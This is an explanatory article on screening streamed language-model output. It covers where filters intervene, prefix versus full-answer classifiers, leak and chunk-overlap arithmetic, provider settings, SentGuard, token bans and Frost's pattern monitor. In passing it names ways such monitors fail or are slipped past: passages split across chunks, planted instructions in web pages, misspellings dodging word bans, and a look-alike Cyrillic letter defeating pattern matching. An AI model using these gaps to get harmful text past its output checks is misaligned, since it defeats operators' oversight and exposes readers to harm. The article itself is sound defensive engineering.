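# Screening partially generated text from language models before it is released

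## How generated text reaches the reader

An output filter checks text written by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and usually either releases the text or blocks it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the training is imperfect. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, point out that a model may produce harmful text in response to either a cleverly designed request or an innocent one, which is why providers generally add a separate check on its output. Most chat products show readers an answer while the model is still writing it. This makes the filter harder to build, because it must judge unfinished text and cannot take back what someone has already read.

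### Tokens and prefixes

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and it often includes the space before a word. The model first uses the request to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. The model then computes new probabilities from the request plus that first token, and the sampling step picks again. This repeats until the sampling step picks a marker that ends the answer. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the model generates token t<sub>i</sub> from the request and the tokens before it, t<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>i−1</sub>. The sequence from the first token to the latest is called the prefix. A filter that checks a prefix can only predict the rest of the answer, because the model has not generated it yet.

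Diffusion language models start from a run of blank positions and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right, so the text generated so far may have gaps.

Tokens are hard to judge one at a time because a word can be split across several. In *Streaming events returned bunched up*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer printed the tokens of an answer with their arrival times. The word "age-old" arrived in two parts, " age" and then "-old", about a quarter of a second apart, while the dozen words up to " age" had all arrived at once. Providers can also split text without regard to tokens. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, describes a setting for how many characters the service collects before each check, which is 50 by default. When it is set to three, the first two pieces of the greeting "Hello,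 I am an agent" are "Hel" and "lo, ", so a program that examined each piece separately would miss the word "Hello".

### From the request to the screen

Streaming means showing an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its service by default generates the whole output before sending it back in one reply. With streaming switched on, the receiving program can print or process the beginning while the model generates the rest. This shortens the reader's wait without making the model faster. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes twelve seconds to finish, and without streaming the reader sees nothing until then.

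The same guide shows a short answer arriving in twelve pieces: "Why", " don't", " scientists", " trust", " atoms", a question mark with a line break, and so on to the end of the punchline, "Because they make up everything!" Suppose a user had asked for a joke and received this answer. A filter could act at four points before the text reached the screen.

A filter could act on the request, before the model has written anything. The request is already complete, which makes it the easiest text to judge, and refusing it requires no generation. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for example, returns an error instead of an answer when it blocks a request. But a harmless request can lead to a harmful answer. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) describe an ordinary question about how toxic pesticides are, whose answer begins giving instructions for making one after several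 paragraphs. They add that a model often works from text the user never wrote, such as web pages and documents, any of which may contain planted instructions.

The next point at which a filter can intervene is the choice of each token, when the model has computed its probabilities and "Why" is among the likely candidates but has not been picked. A filter with access to this step can set the probability of a forbidden token to zero so that it cannot appear, but it must do so before the rest of the sentence is written. It also needs control over the generating program, and a customer renting a model over the internet has only partial control. Defences that read a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while writing, face the same obstacle. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) observe in *Predict, Don't React* that these defences need access to the model's internals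 and are tied to one architecture and one version of the model.

Once the sampling step has picked "Why", the word exists only on the provider's server. It is released when the server sends it to the reader or the receiving program, and after that nobody can reliably get it back. A filter placed just before release holds text until it has checked it. Both large cloud providers work this way by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls this synchronous mode, in which the service collects one or more chunks (runs of text that are checked or released together) and scans them before sending them on. This delays the text for the reader, and deciding how much to hold is a separate design problem.

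The last position for the filter is after release. In the asynchronous mode that AWS offers, chunks go out as soon as they are ready while the scan runs in the background. If the scan finds something, the service blocks any further text. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a similar option, in which the warning comes within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The joke about atoms is under 70 characters long, so a reader could have finished it before any warning came. In one of Microsoft's sample logs, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and a detector for copyrighted text ends the stream after some of the lyrics have appeared. Its message covers a stretch of 991 characters, all of them already sent. The customer's own application has to remove them from the screen. When Microsoft announced this option, it restricted it to customers it had approved and warned them that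 readers might see some harmful passages that the ordinary filter would have caught. The later documentation opens it to everyone.

A provider can occupy several of these positions at once. Microsoft also offers checks, still in preview, for agents (models that operate other software). These checks cover what the model sends to a tool and what the tool sends back. If a filter cuts an answer short, the last message to the receiving program includes a code indicating this. The code is "refusal" according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, and "content_filter" on Azure.

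### Reading the whole answer or reading the prefix

Li and colleagues call a check on the complete answer full detection and a check made while the answer is being generated partial detection. Full detection can take the whole answer into account, including a disclaimer in the first paragraph and the "However" that cancels it in the fourth. But the provider must either withhold the entire answer until the check is done, which loses the benefit of streaming, or show the answer first and judge it afterwards. OpenAI's moderation scores are a form of full detection, since a developer who requests them with a streamed answer receives them only when the output is complete. OpenAI warns developers in its guide that partial text may be harder to evaluate.

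Lenin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an answer that begins, "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It may go on to a refusal, a textbook-style overview, or a working procedure. Stopping the answer here will cut off chemistry students, but a filter that waits until it is certain may already have let through the first steps of the procedure. One compromise between judging every token and judging only the finished answer is to check each sentence as the model completes it. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes this approach, arguing that single tokens carry only fragments of meaning and so lead to unstable decisions.

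Classifiers trained on complete answers can lose accuracy when they screen partial ones. Li and colleagues tested such classifiers both ways on about 2,900 pairs of request and answer. The largest, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5, passed 93% of the acceptable answers when run on each whole answer, but only 63% when run on the growing prefix after every token. Checking prefixes did raise the share of harmful answers it caught from 92% to 98%. One likely reason for this pattern is that a check repeated hundreds of times in one answer has hundreds of chances to misfire, even though the test let a rule require up to ten harmful verdicts before stopping. The loss varies a good deal between models. ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier, went from passing 97% of acceptable answers to passing 91%.

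### Four errors, and how to count them

Any filter can stop an acceptable answer (a false stop) or let a harmful one run to its end (missed harm). Lenin and colleagues note that streaming adds two more errors. A filter may stop too early, because the prefix looked dangerous even though the answer would have stayed acceptable. It may also stop too late, after the reader has seen text that breaks the policy (a leak).

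A premature stop is a false stop that happens because the filter judged too soon, and a few more words would have prevented it. Some other false stops happen because the filter misjudges the text itself, perhaps because of one alarming word, and it would object to the complete answer as well. The two kinds need different remedies, but they look identical in live use because the model never writes the rest of an answer that the filter has cut off. A test on recorded answers can separate them, because the filter can read each answer to the end.

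The usual measures of accuracy are calculated from a four-cell table. The counts below are for HaloGuard 2.0, a guard (the trained classifier inside an output filter) published by Astroware AI. The company's developers ran it on XSTest-Response, a set of 446 answers to requests that sound risky but are benign. Lenin and colleagues report the share of unsafe answers and the approximate number of errors, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

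| | Guard flagged it | Guard passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 73 | 5 | 78 |
| Acceptable answers | 20 | 348 | 368 |
| Total | 93 | 353 | 446 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really were unsafe: 73 of 93, or 78%. Recall is the share of unsafe answers that the guard flagged: 73 of 78, or 94%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that the guard flagged by mistake: 20 of 368, or 5.4%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

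F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is 85%. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a guard that flags everything cannot get a high F1 because its precision would be very low despite perfect recall. The 348 acceptable answers that passed do not affect F1.

These numbers don't carry over well from one set of answers to another. On WildGuardTest, a set of 1,689 answers with nearly the same share of unsafe ones, the same guard with the same settings had a slightly lower false-positive rate, 4.9%, but missed 30% of the unsafe answers, compared with 6% on XSTest-Response. Precision also depends on how common unsafe answers are. If a product produced one unsafe answer in a thousand, and the recall and false-positive rate in the table still held, the guard would stop about 9 unsafe answers and about 540 acceptable ones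 in every 10,000, for a precision below 2%. The real figure would probably be higher, because XSTest-Response is designed to provoke false stops and everyday requests should cause fewer. Still, anyone choosing a guard for ordinary traffic learns more from its false-positive rate than from its precision on a test set where one answer in six is unsafe.

"Macro F1", a common headline figure, has more than one meaning. Li and colleagues use it for the average of two F1 scores on a single test set, one for spotting harmful answers and one for spotting acceptable ones. Lenin and colleagues use it for the average across six test sets, so their 83.6 is not comparable with the 97 that Li and colleagues report for their best models.

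The table also has only two cells for errors, so it cannot show all four. A premature stop counts as a false positive, like every other false stop, and a late stop counts as a success because the guard did eventually flag the answer. Kavumba and colleagues at SB Intuitions, a Japanese company, counted late stops separately when they tested their own guard, StreamGuard, on 813 unsafe answers. The largest version had a recall of 95.1%, made up of 92.6% stopped on time and 2.5% stopped late. They count a stop as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence in which the harm begins, so the reader may already have seen most of that sentence.

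## How much text to hold back before checking it

A filter that collects more text before checking it has more context, but the reader waits longer. Developers can hold the whole answer until it passes, hold and check it one chunk at a time, or release each token immediately and check the text shortly afterward.

This comparison uses the model from the previous section, which writes 50 tokens a second and takes twelve seconds to write a 600-token answer. Each check takes an assumed 0.3 seconds. This is on the slow side, since Microsoft tells customers to expect roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point at which its filters intervene.

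### Delay, leaks and the number of checks

If the filter holds the whole answer, the reader waits 12 seconds for the model and 0.3 seconds for the check, then receives everything at once. The filter checks the complete text once, and nothing it flags as harmful is released. Some products work this way even when the customer asks for streaming. For example, the AI Security product from F5, a network-security company, collects the full streamed answer from the model's provider and passes it on in one piece.

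With chunks of 200 tokens, the first words appear after 4.3 seconds and the answer needs three checks. With sentences of 20 tokens, the first words appear after 0.7 seconds and the answer needs 30 checks. The last words arrive at 12.3 seconds in both cases because the model can keep writing while a check runs, but the 200-token chunks reach the reader in three bursts four seconds apart.

Releasing at once removes the delay and creates a leak. Suppose the filter checks every 200 tokens and the harm begins at token 201. The second chunk is complete at token 400, eight seconds in. The check finishes at 8.3 seconds, by which time the model has written 415 tokens and the reader has all of them, including 215 that break the policy. In general:

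largest leak = chunk length + (tokens per second × checking time)

Checking more often reduces the leak here much more than using a faster guard. Checking every 20 tokens reduces it from 215 tokens to 35, while shortening each check to 0.1 seconds reduces it only to 205.

| | First words appear | Largest leak | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all 600 tokens | 12.3 s | none | 1 |
| Hold 200-token chunks | 4.3 s | none | 3 |
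| Hold 20-token sentences | 0.7 s | none | 30 |
| Release at once, check every 200 tokens | at once | 215 tokens | 3 |
| Release at once, check every 20 tokens | at once | 35 tokens | 30 |

The leak figures in the table are based on the generous assumption that the guard recognises harm from its first token. If it instead needs 30 tokens of harmful text, held chunks can leak too. When the harm begins in the last 29 tokens of a 200-token chunk, the guard passes the chunk and the harmful tokens are released with it. This would happen to about one harmful answer in seven if the harm were equally likely to begin anywhere in a chunk. With 20-token sentences it happens every time, because no single sentence contains 30 tokens, and between 10 and 29 harmful tokens are released before the guard has enough text to recognise the harm. Besides requiring more checks, very short chunks force the filter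 to judge each one before the model has written much of what follows. If the filter releases text at once and checks every 200 tokens, needing 30 harmful tokens raises the largest leak from 215 tokens to 244.

Chunk length also matters for short answers. An answer of 150 tokens never fills a 200-token chunk, so the filter checks it only once, at the end. If the system holds each chunk until it has been checked, the reader waits as long as they would without streaming. If the system releases text immediately, the reader has the complete answer before the check begins.

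### Why chunks need to overlap

A guard that reads each chunk separately can block harmless text or miss sensitive text when a passage is split between chunks. If one chunk ends with "Scammers often write:" and the next opens with a threatening message demanding money, the second chunk looks like a real threat on its own, and the guard may block a useful warning. If a sixteen-digit card number is split evenly between two chunks, neither contains the full number, so both pass. Blocklists have the same problem on a smaller scale, and holding back a few characters is often enough to solve it.

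The usual remedy is to overlap the checks, so that each one covers the new chunk and the end of the previous one. If every chunk has 200 new tokens and the overlap is 50, the second check covers tokens 151 to 400 and the third covers 351 to 600. Any passage of up to 50 tokens, including the card number, then falls entirely within at least one check. However, if the filter releases each chunk as soon as it passes, it has already released tokens 151 to 200 before the second check covers them. The overlap can help the guard recognise the card number, but only after the reader has been shown the first eight digits.

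Longer passages still get split. If a set of instructions runs from token 121 to token 240, the first check covers 80 of its 120 tokens and the second covers 90, so neither covers the whole set. A check can also miss earlier context. If the warning about scammers comes at token 100 and the sample message at token 210, the second check includes the message without the warning. A larger overlap keeps more text together, but long enough passages can still be split.

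The guard can instead read the whole prefix at every check. This preserves all the context, but the guard rereads the early text each time. For the 600-token answer, it reads 1,200 tokens in total over three checks, compared with 700 with the fixed overlap of 50. Over thirty checks, one after each 20-token sentence, it reads 9,300. A guard that stores its earlier computations can avoid most of this repetition.

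### What the providers' settings do

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for adding checks to applications built on language models. According to NVIDIA's *Streaming Configuration*, it checks the complete answer before returning it unless developers explicitly turn on checking in chunks. Developers can then adjust three settings. "chunk_size" is the number of tokens that triggers a check, "context_size" is the number of recent tokens kept as context, and "stream_first" determines whether text is released before it is checked. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* gives the defaults as 200, 50 and True. With these defaults, the toolkit releases text immediately and checks it afterwards.

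NVIDIA's developer post *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. It warns that chunks of 128 tokens shorten the delay but may miss violations that cross a chunk boundary. The post also claims that checking chunk by chunk keeps unsafe content out of partial answers, but this can be true only when stream_first is off. When it is on, the post acknowledges, objectionable text may already have reached the user by the time the error message arrives, and the application has to deal with it.

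NVIDIA also timed 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o with streaming on and off. The first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The slowest request took 0.93 seconds with streaming and 7.42 without. But NVIDIA ran this test with the default settings, so the first tokens went out before any check on the output. The test measures how much sooner a reader sees text when the filter stops holding it, and is not a good measure of the delay from checking in chunks. With stream_first off, the reader would wait for the model to write 200 tokens and for the guard to check them, and NVIDIA gives no timings for that.

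Microsoft has the opposite default and holds text until it has passed the filter. Microsoft's *Content filtering* does not state the size of the buffer, so customers have to measure the delay themselves. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting note from Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, describes text arriving slowly and "in big chunks". The note says some users fixed this by switching to the asynchronous filter. The text then streams smoothly because readers receive it before it has been checked.

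Microsoft recommends its default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal development tools and creative-writing assistants, provided the application can remove text from the screen. In asynchronous mode, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens of English at four characters a token, which is close to the 215-token leak in the example above. While the stream runs, the service also reports a "check_offset", which marks how far it has checked, so an application can tell which words on screen are still unchecked. If the filter flags copyrighted text only after release, Microsoft's commitment to protect customers against copyright claims may not cover it.

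Text can be held back and still be released unchecked. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The application can find out only by looking for an error message in the filter results. Anyone assessing a filter should ask what happens to held text when a check times out, because a provider could choose to withhold the text instead of releasing it.

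AWS's asynchronous mode avoids the delay of the default synchronous mode, but it can't mask sensitive information, such as by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, because masking has to happen before the text is released. For agents, AWS checks every 50 characters by default. That is about a dozen tokens, so a 600-token answer needs nearly 50 checks. AWS notes that a larger interval means larger chunks and fewer checks. Kong's intermediary software, which can pass a model's output to AWS for checking, has a similar setting, and Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* uses 50 tokens as an example. More importantly, Kong's software checks only requests by default, so a customer who wants answers checked has to turn that on.

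Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* describes two ways to divide the text. The application can send a separate batch for checking each time N new characters accumulate, or it can send the latest N characters after every X new ones. If N is 500 and X is 100, each check in the second method repeats 400 characters from the previous one. Alibaba Cloud recommends this sliding window for both accuracy and perceived waiting time. However, its high-performance service, meant for customers who want each check to take under 100 milliseconds, suits separate batches, so customers who need the fastest checks may have to give up the overlap. With every batch, the application also sends an identifier for the answer so that the service can link the checks, and it marks the last batch as final.

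### Checking at the end of each sentence

Fixed-length chunks often end in the middle of a thought. *SentGuard*, by researchers at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, ends them at punctuation instead. The researchers object to checking after every token because the verdicts are unstable and an answer of T tokens requires T checks. They expect the instability to be worst in the long reasoning that some models write before they answer, where evidence of harm builds up gradually.

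Their "sentences" are short chunks that end at any comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, or the Chinese equivalent, and average about 10 tokens. The splitting rule doesn't make exceptions for abbreviations, decimals, web addresses or program code, so it would cut "3.5" in two. It also sets no maximum length. A long list without punctuation would stay in the buffer until the model wrote one of these marks or finished the answer, so a working product would need a limit.

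The filter runs in parallel with the model. The model writes the first sentence into a hidden buffer. While it writes the second, the guard reads the user's request together with the first sentence, and if the verdict is "safe", the filter releases that sentence. While the model writes the third, the guard reads the request and the first two, and so on. The guard always has the whole prefix, which avoids the problem of passages too long for an overlap. The researchers estimate the total time as:

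total time = N/v + (M − 1) × max(0, D − N/(M × v)) + D

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, v the model's speed, M the number of sentences and D the time for one check. The middle term is the delay that builds up when checking a sentence takes longer than writing the next one. In the example with 20-token sentences, each sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write and 0.3 to check, so the middle term is zero and the answer finishes at 12.3 seconds. If each check took 0.5 seconds, the filter would fall another 0.1 seconds behind at each of 29 sentences, and the answer would finish at 15.4 seconds. If the model paused for every 0.3-second check, the answer would finish at 21 seconds.

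The researchers applied this formula to recorded answers averaging 160 tokens and 16 sentences, with a measured checking time of 36 milliseconds per sentence. For models writing between 20 and 160 tokens a second, the parallel filter delayed the end of the answer by 36 milliseconds, the time needed to check the last sentence, while pausing for every check delayed it by 576. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote sentences faster than the guard could check them, and the parallel filter's delay rose to about a tenth of a second. These calculations don't account for network delays or for a guard busy with other users. The first words still have to wait until the first sentence is written and checked, which would take about a quarter of a second at 50 tokens a second.

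To train and test the guard, the researchers built StreamSafe, a collection of about 8,900 complete conversations and 52,600 partial ones. Some of the conversations come from a public safety dataset, Aegis 2.0. For the rest, the researchers generated potentially harmful requests and had language models write both a safe and an unsafe answer to each. Every unsafe answer is marked at the sentence where evidence of harm first appears. From each unsafe answer, the researchers took up to two prefixes ending before that sentence, which they labelled safe, and up to three ending at or after it, which they labelled unsafe along with the full answer. From each safe answer, they took one early prefix and the whole text. A third label, "uncertain", is for prefixes that show signs of risk but not enough evidence. The researchers checked only some of the labels by hand.

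SentGuard is a 4-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, trained first on whole conversations and then on a mixture of whole and partial ones. The researchers compared it with seven other models on five test sets. The most relevant of the seven models is Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard twice SentGuard's size that the Qwen team designed to judge every token. The table shows the share of unsafe answers that each guard flagged within the first two sentences, and the share of acceptable answers that it flagged at any point.

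| Test set | SentGuard: unsafe, flagged within two sentences | SentGuard: acceptable, flagged | Qwen3Guard-Stream: unsafe, flagged within two sentences | Qwen3Guard-Stream: acceptable, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 7.9% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 15.2% | 92.0% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 4.6% | 89.7% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 4.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 4.8% | 36.9% | 12.6% |

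SentGuard flagged more unsafe answers early on every set, by a very large margin on WildGuardTest. Its advantage on StreamSafe is less surprising, since it trained on other conversations from the same collection. The false-positive rates are much closer, averaging 7.4% for SentGuard and 9.3% for the token-level guard, which did slightly better on XSTest and WildGuardTest. This is weak support for the claim that token-level checks cause frequent false stops. In the test, every guard received the answers sentence by sentence, so the table compares two guards and not two ways of spacing the checks. The test by Li and colleagues is better evidence on spacing, because they ran the same classifiers both once per answer and after every token, but they did not try checking after each sentence.

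*SentGuard* calculates its early-detection scores by counting sentences from the start of the answer, even on StreamSafe, where the onset of harm is known. A guard that flags a harmless opening sentence therefore gets full credit if the answer turns harmful ten sentences later, even though the flag was a guess. All the published scores also treat "uncertain" verdicts as unsafe. The paper describes a looser rule that would let uncertain text through and should cause fewer false stops, but it reports no scores for that rule.

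The experiments most clearly support training on partial answers. When the researchers trained the same model on complete conversations only, the share of unsafe answers flagged within two sentences fell from 88.7% to 61.3% on WildGuardTest and from 89.8% to 66.9% on StreamSafe. They gave no false-positive rates for this comparison, so some of the difference may come from a guard that flags more answers overall, including safe ones. Model size mattered much less, as versions built on models from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters all flagged between 89.5% and 89.8% of StreamSafe's unsafe answers within two sentences. Training on partial answers did not obviously harm the guard's judgement of complete ones. SentGuard's average F1 on complete answers was 88.7%, about the same as the 88.5% of Qwen3Guard's whole-answer version.

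## Blocking listed words and patterns

Some policies are simple enough to write as a list. A company may forbid its chatbot to mention an unannounced product, or a publisher may forbid the lyrics of a particular song. A filter can enforce either rule without a guard that interprets the text. It can block tokens before the sampling step picks them, or it can check the characters the model has already written and withhold listed phrases. The example below is a blocklist containing "blue falcon", the code name of an imaginary product.

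### Forbidding tokens inside the model

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and each token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Subtracting 100 from a token's score makes its probability so small that sampling will never pick it in practice. The other tokens' probabilities then all rise by the same factor. Suppose that after "the blue" the model gives " falcon" 60%, " sky" 20%, " whale" 10% and everything else 10%. Banning " falcon" raises " sky" to 50% and " whale" to 25%. vLLM, open-source software for running language models, has a "logit_bias" setting that adjusts scores this way.

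Banning the token " falcon" usually leaves several other ways to write the word. After an opening quotation mark, "falcon" has no leading space, so it is a different token. "Falcon" and "FALCON" are also tokenized differently. The model can also assemble the word from smaller pieces, such as " fal" and "con". These alternatives become more likely after the ban because the rest of the sentence still favors the same word.

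Banning the pieces of a listed word as well would block too many other words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as the token "cat" followed by "atonic". Banning "cat" would also ban every other word that begins with that token.

vLLM's "bad_words" setting is more selective. It looks at the whole sequence of tokens that makes up a listed word and forbids only the last one, and only when that token would complete the sequence. If the model writes "blue falcon" as " blue", " fal" and "con", the setting leaves all three tokens available elsewhere and forbids "con" only after " blue fal". This prevents most of the over-blocking, but the ban still applies to particular token sequences. If the model splits the same letters differently, the phrase gets through unless that sequence is on the list too.

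A last-token ban also takes effect late, after the model has written "blue fal". It might then write "blue fallow deer", or misspell the name as "blue falcn", which any reader would recognise. Paech and colleagues mention a benchmark by Jon and colleagues (2023) in which models got around bans with small spelling changes and closely related word forms. Whatever the model writes instead becomes part of the prefix, so a ban on one word can change the subject of the whole paragraph. The ban also applies when the word is harmless in context, for example when the model names something it is refusing to discuss.

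Long lists make this much worse. Paech and colleagues tested lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to remove clichés such as "voice barely above a whisper" from machine-written fiction. GPT-5 graded 1,000 stories for each method out of 100. The unmodified model scored 68. With 8,000 patterns banned by token, the score fell to 28, and the stories were repetitive, misspelled and sometimes incoherent. The researchers consider token bans unusable even at 2,000 patterns. However, their version bans the first token of every pattern wherever it occurs, so the result probably overstates the damage that a last-token ban would do.

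Their own method, the Antislop Sampler, waits until a complete listed pattern has appeared. It then goes back to the token where the pattern began, lowers that token's probability and samples again:

new probability = old probability × 10<sup>−10s</sup>

The strength s runs from 0, which has no effect, to 1, which is effectively a complete ban. At lower strengths, a pattern can still appear when the model has no good alternative. In the researchers' example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list with a strength of 0.2. The word's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "Mural", has only 0.0005. That is too far behind to pass the sampler's cut-off, so "tapestry" stays. This leniency suits a list of clichés, but phrases that must never be released need a strength of 1.

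At full strength the sampler removed every listed pattern, and the stories scored slightly higher than the unmodified model's. But going back and rewriting reduced tokens generated per second by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. The researchers call these worst-case figures, since few applications need such long lists and their lists targeted phrases the model tends to use. The method also works only if the application has not yet released the phrase. A streaming product must hold back the characters of "blue falcon" to be able to rewrite them, and this need to hold text back is also the main problem in matching characters.

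### Matching characters in the output

A filter that matches characters is unaffected by how the model divided the text into tokens. It joins the pieces before matching, so it finds "blue falcon" whether the phrase arrives in two pieces or five. To catch "Blue Falcon" as well, the filter can search a lowercase copy of the text and release the original if it finds no match.

In 1975, Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published a method that reads the text once and looks for all the listed phrases together. It is faster than the simple approach of comparing every phrase with every position in the text, which gets slow when the list has thousands of phrases.

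Before any text arrives, the program builds a tree of all the beginnings of listed phrases. One branch runs "b", "bl", "blu" and so on to "blue falcon", and the other runs "f", "fa", "fal" and so on to "fall guy". The program also gives each beginning a fallback link to the longest other beginning that it ends with, or to the root if there is none. The link from "blue fal" leads to "fal", because "blue fal" ends with "fal" and "fall guy" starts with it.

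The program then reads one character at a time. If the character continues the current branch of the tree, the program moves one step along it. If not, it follows the fallback link and tries the character again from there, repeating this until the character fits or the program is back at the root. Say the model has written "blue fal" and the next letter is "l". "Blue falcon" needs a "c" there, so the program falls back to the "fal" of "fall guy", where "l" fits, and moves to "fall" without rereading anything. When it reaches the end of a branch, it has found a listed phrase.

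Each character moves the program at most one step further from the root, and each fallback moves it at least one step back, so there can't be more fallbacks than characters. A 600-token answer of about 2,400 characters therefore needs at most about 4,800 moves, however many phrases are on the list.

### Holding back the start of a phrase

The program's place in the tree also determines how much text to hold. It is always the longest ending of the text so far that could be the start of a listed phrase. The filter holds that ending and releases everything before it. When the model has written "the blue fal", the filter releases "the " and holds "blue fal". What happens next depends on the next few characters:

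| Text written so far | Released | Held |
|---|---|---|
| the blue fal | "the " | "blue fal" |
| the blue fall | "the blue " | "fall" |
| the blue fallen | everything | nothing |
| the blue falcon | "the " | the filter blocks "blue falcon" |

"Blue falcon" has eleven characters, counting the space, so the filter holds back at most ten at a time. An eleventh either completes the phrase or shows that at least the first held character is safe to release. In general, the filter holds at most one character fewer than the longest listed phrase contains. At 50 tokens a second, the model writes ten characters in about a twentieth of a second, and most text isn't delayed because it doesn't match the start of a listed phrase. When the model finishes its answer, the filter releases whatever it still holds.

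vLLM already does something similar for stop strings, which are phrases that end the answer when the model writes them. The software looks for them in the decoded text and by default leaves them out of what it returns. During streaming, vLLM holds back some characters so that the beginning of a stop string does not slip out. A developer could use stop strings as a crude blocklist, although the answer would simply break off at the forbidden phrase.

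The hold-back rule gets harder to apply when a phrase should match only whole words. Someone who blocks "blue falcon" may not mind "blue falconry". The filter therefore has to hold all eleven characters of "blue falcon" until it sees whether the next character is a space or full stop, which confirms the match, or a letter such as "r", which rules it out.

Some patterns have no maximum length. For example, a developer might want to block any line that contains "password" and later a colon, with anything in between. Holding back a fixed number of characters or overlapping chunks by a fixed amount can miss such matches, so the matching program has to save its progress from one chunk to the next.

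### Frost's monitor

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) deals with both problems for rules slightly more complicated than a list. Christopher Frost, the founder of the Singapore company HEOSSI, describes the monitor in its product Bee. Each rule consists of two patterns, and an answer breaks the rule once both have matched, in either order and at any distance apart. The rules are in a fixed order, so if one chunk completes two of them, the monitor records the earlier one as the reason. Once the monitor has blocked an answer, nothing later can unblock it.

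The obvious way to enforce such rules is to search the whole prefix again after every chunk. Frost uses this method as his reference and asks whether a monitor that reads each character only once can make exactly the same decisions. Such a monitor has to store how far each possible match has progressed, the last character, and which patterns have definitely matched.

A match is stable if no further text can undo it and provisional if it depends on the text ending where it currently does. Frost's example is a rule with the whole words "color" and "shape", and an answer that arrives in four chunks:

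| Chunk | Text so far | "color" | "shape" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | color | provisional match | no match | release |
| "s " | colors | no match | no match | release |
| "color " | colors color | stable match | no match | release |
| "shape" | colors color shape | stable match | provisional match | withhold |

After the first chunk, "color" looks like a whole word because nothing follows it. The "s" in the second chunk turns the word into "colors", so it no longer matches. A monitor that had permanently recorded the first match would have been wrong. In the third chunk, a space follows "color", so the match is stable. The fourth chunk completes the rule, and the monitor withholds that chunk.

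The monitor does this even though "shape" is only a provisional match and the next letter could have been an "s". The same text can therefore get a different verdict if it is divided differently. The monitor would have released "shapes" if it had arrived whole in the fourth chunk, but it stops at "shape" when the "s" comes in a separate chunk. Frost claims that the way the text is divided doesn't affect the decision, but his own example contradicts this for whole-word patterns. Waiting for one more character whenever a provisional match would complete a rule should remove the discrepancy, though it would add a very short delay.

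Frost proves that for any list of rules in his pattern language, any text and any division of that text into chunks, the monitor and the reference search make the same decision after every chunk, up to and including the first decision to block. Both are given the same chunks, so the theorem doesn't rule out different verdicts when the same text is divided differently.

The proof has two steps, the first of which goes character by character. Any match that includes the next character either started earlier, in which case the monitor has stored its progress, or starts at that character, which the monitor also checks. The stored information therefore leads to the same matches as a fresh search of the whole prefix. Word boundaries need separate handling because they depend on a character that hasn't arrived. At the end of each chunk, the monitor makes a temporary copy of its state and processes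 the copy as if the text ended there. It reports matches from the copy but continues from the original, so a provisional match never affects the original state.

The second step compares the monitor with the reference search chunk by chunk. If both give the same result for every pattern, they identify the same complete pairs, and the fixed order makes them select the same rule. Since the monitor makes its decision before releasing the chunk, both withhold the same chunk.

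Frost also tested the two versions that HEOSSI uses, in Python and TypeScript, because a proof about a design doesn't guarantee that the program follows it. He took 37 texts that should trigger the company's rules and ran each one whole, then split in two at every possible point, for 1,653 cases. He added 10,000 generated texts, including near misses, line breaks and unusual characters, and split each at random in ten ways. In all 101,653 cases, both versions made the same decision as the reference search after every chunk. They also matched it in a further 100,345 cases with a public set of rules.

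These tests show that the programs do what the rules specify, but they don't measure how much harmful text the rules catch. HEOSSI has only four rules in production and keeps them private, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the results when Frost wrote. The pattern language is also limited to plain English letters, digits and punctuation, so a pattern for "color" doesn't match if someone replaces an "o" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter.

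Frost's timings compare the monitor with Python's built-in search, which rereads the whole prefix after every chunk. The text was 16,384 characters (roughly 4,000 tokens) and contained nothing to block.

| Characters per chunk | Frost's monitor | Searching the whole prefix again |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37.8 ms | 769.5 ms |
| 32 | 31.4 ms | 192.7 ms |
| 64 | 30.2 ms | 96.6 ms |
| 128 | 29.6 ms | 48.4 ms |
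| 512 | 29.4 ms | 12.4 ms |

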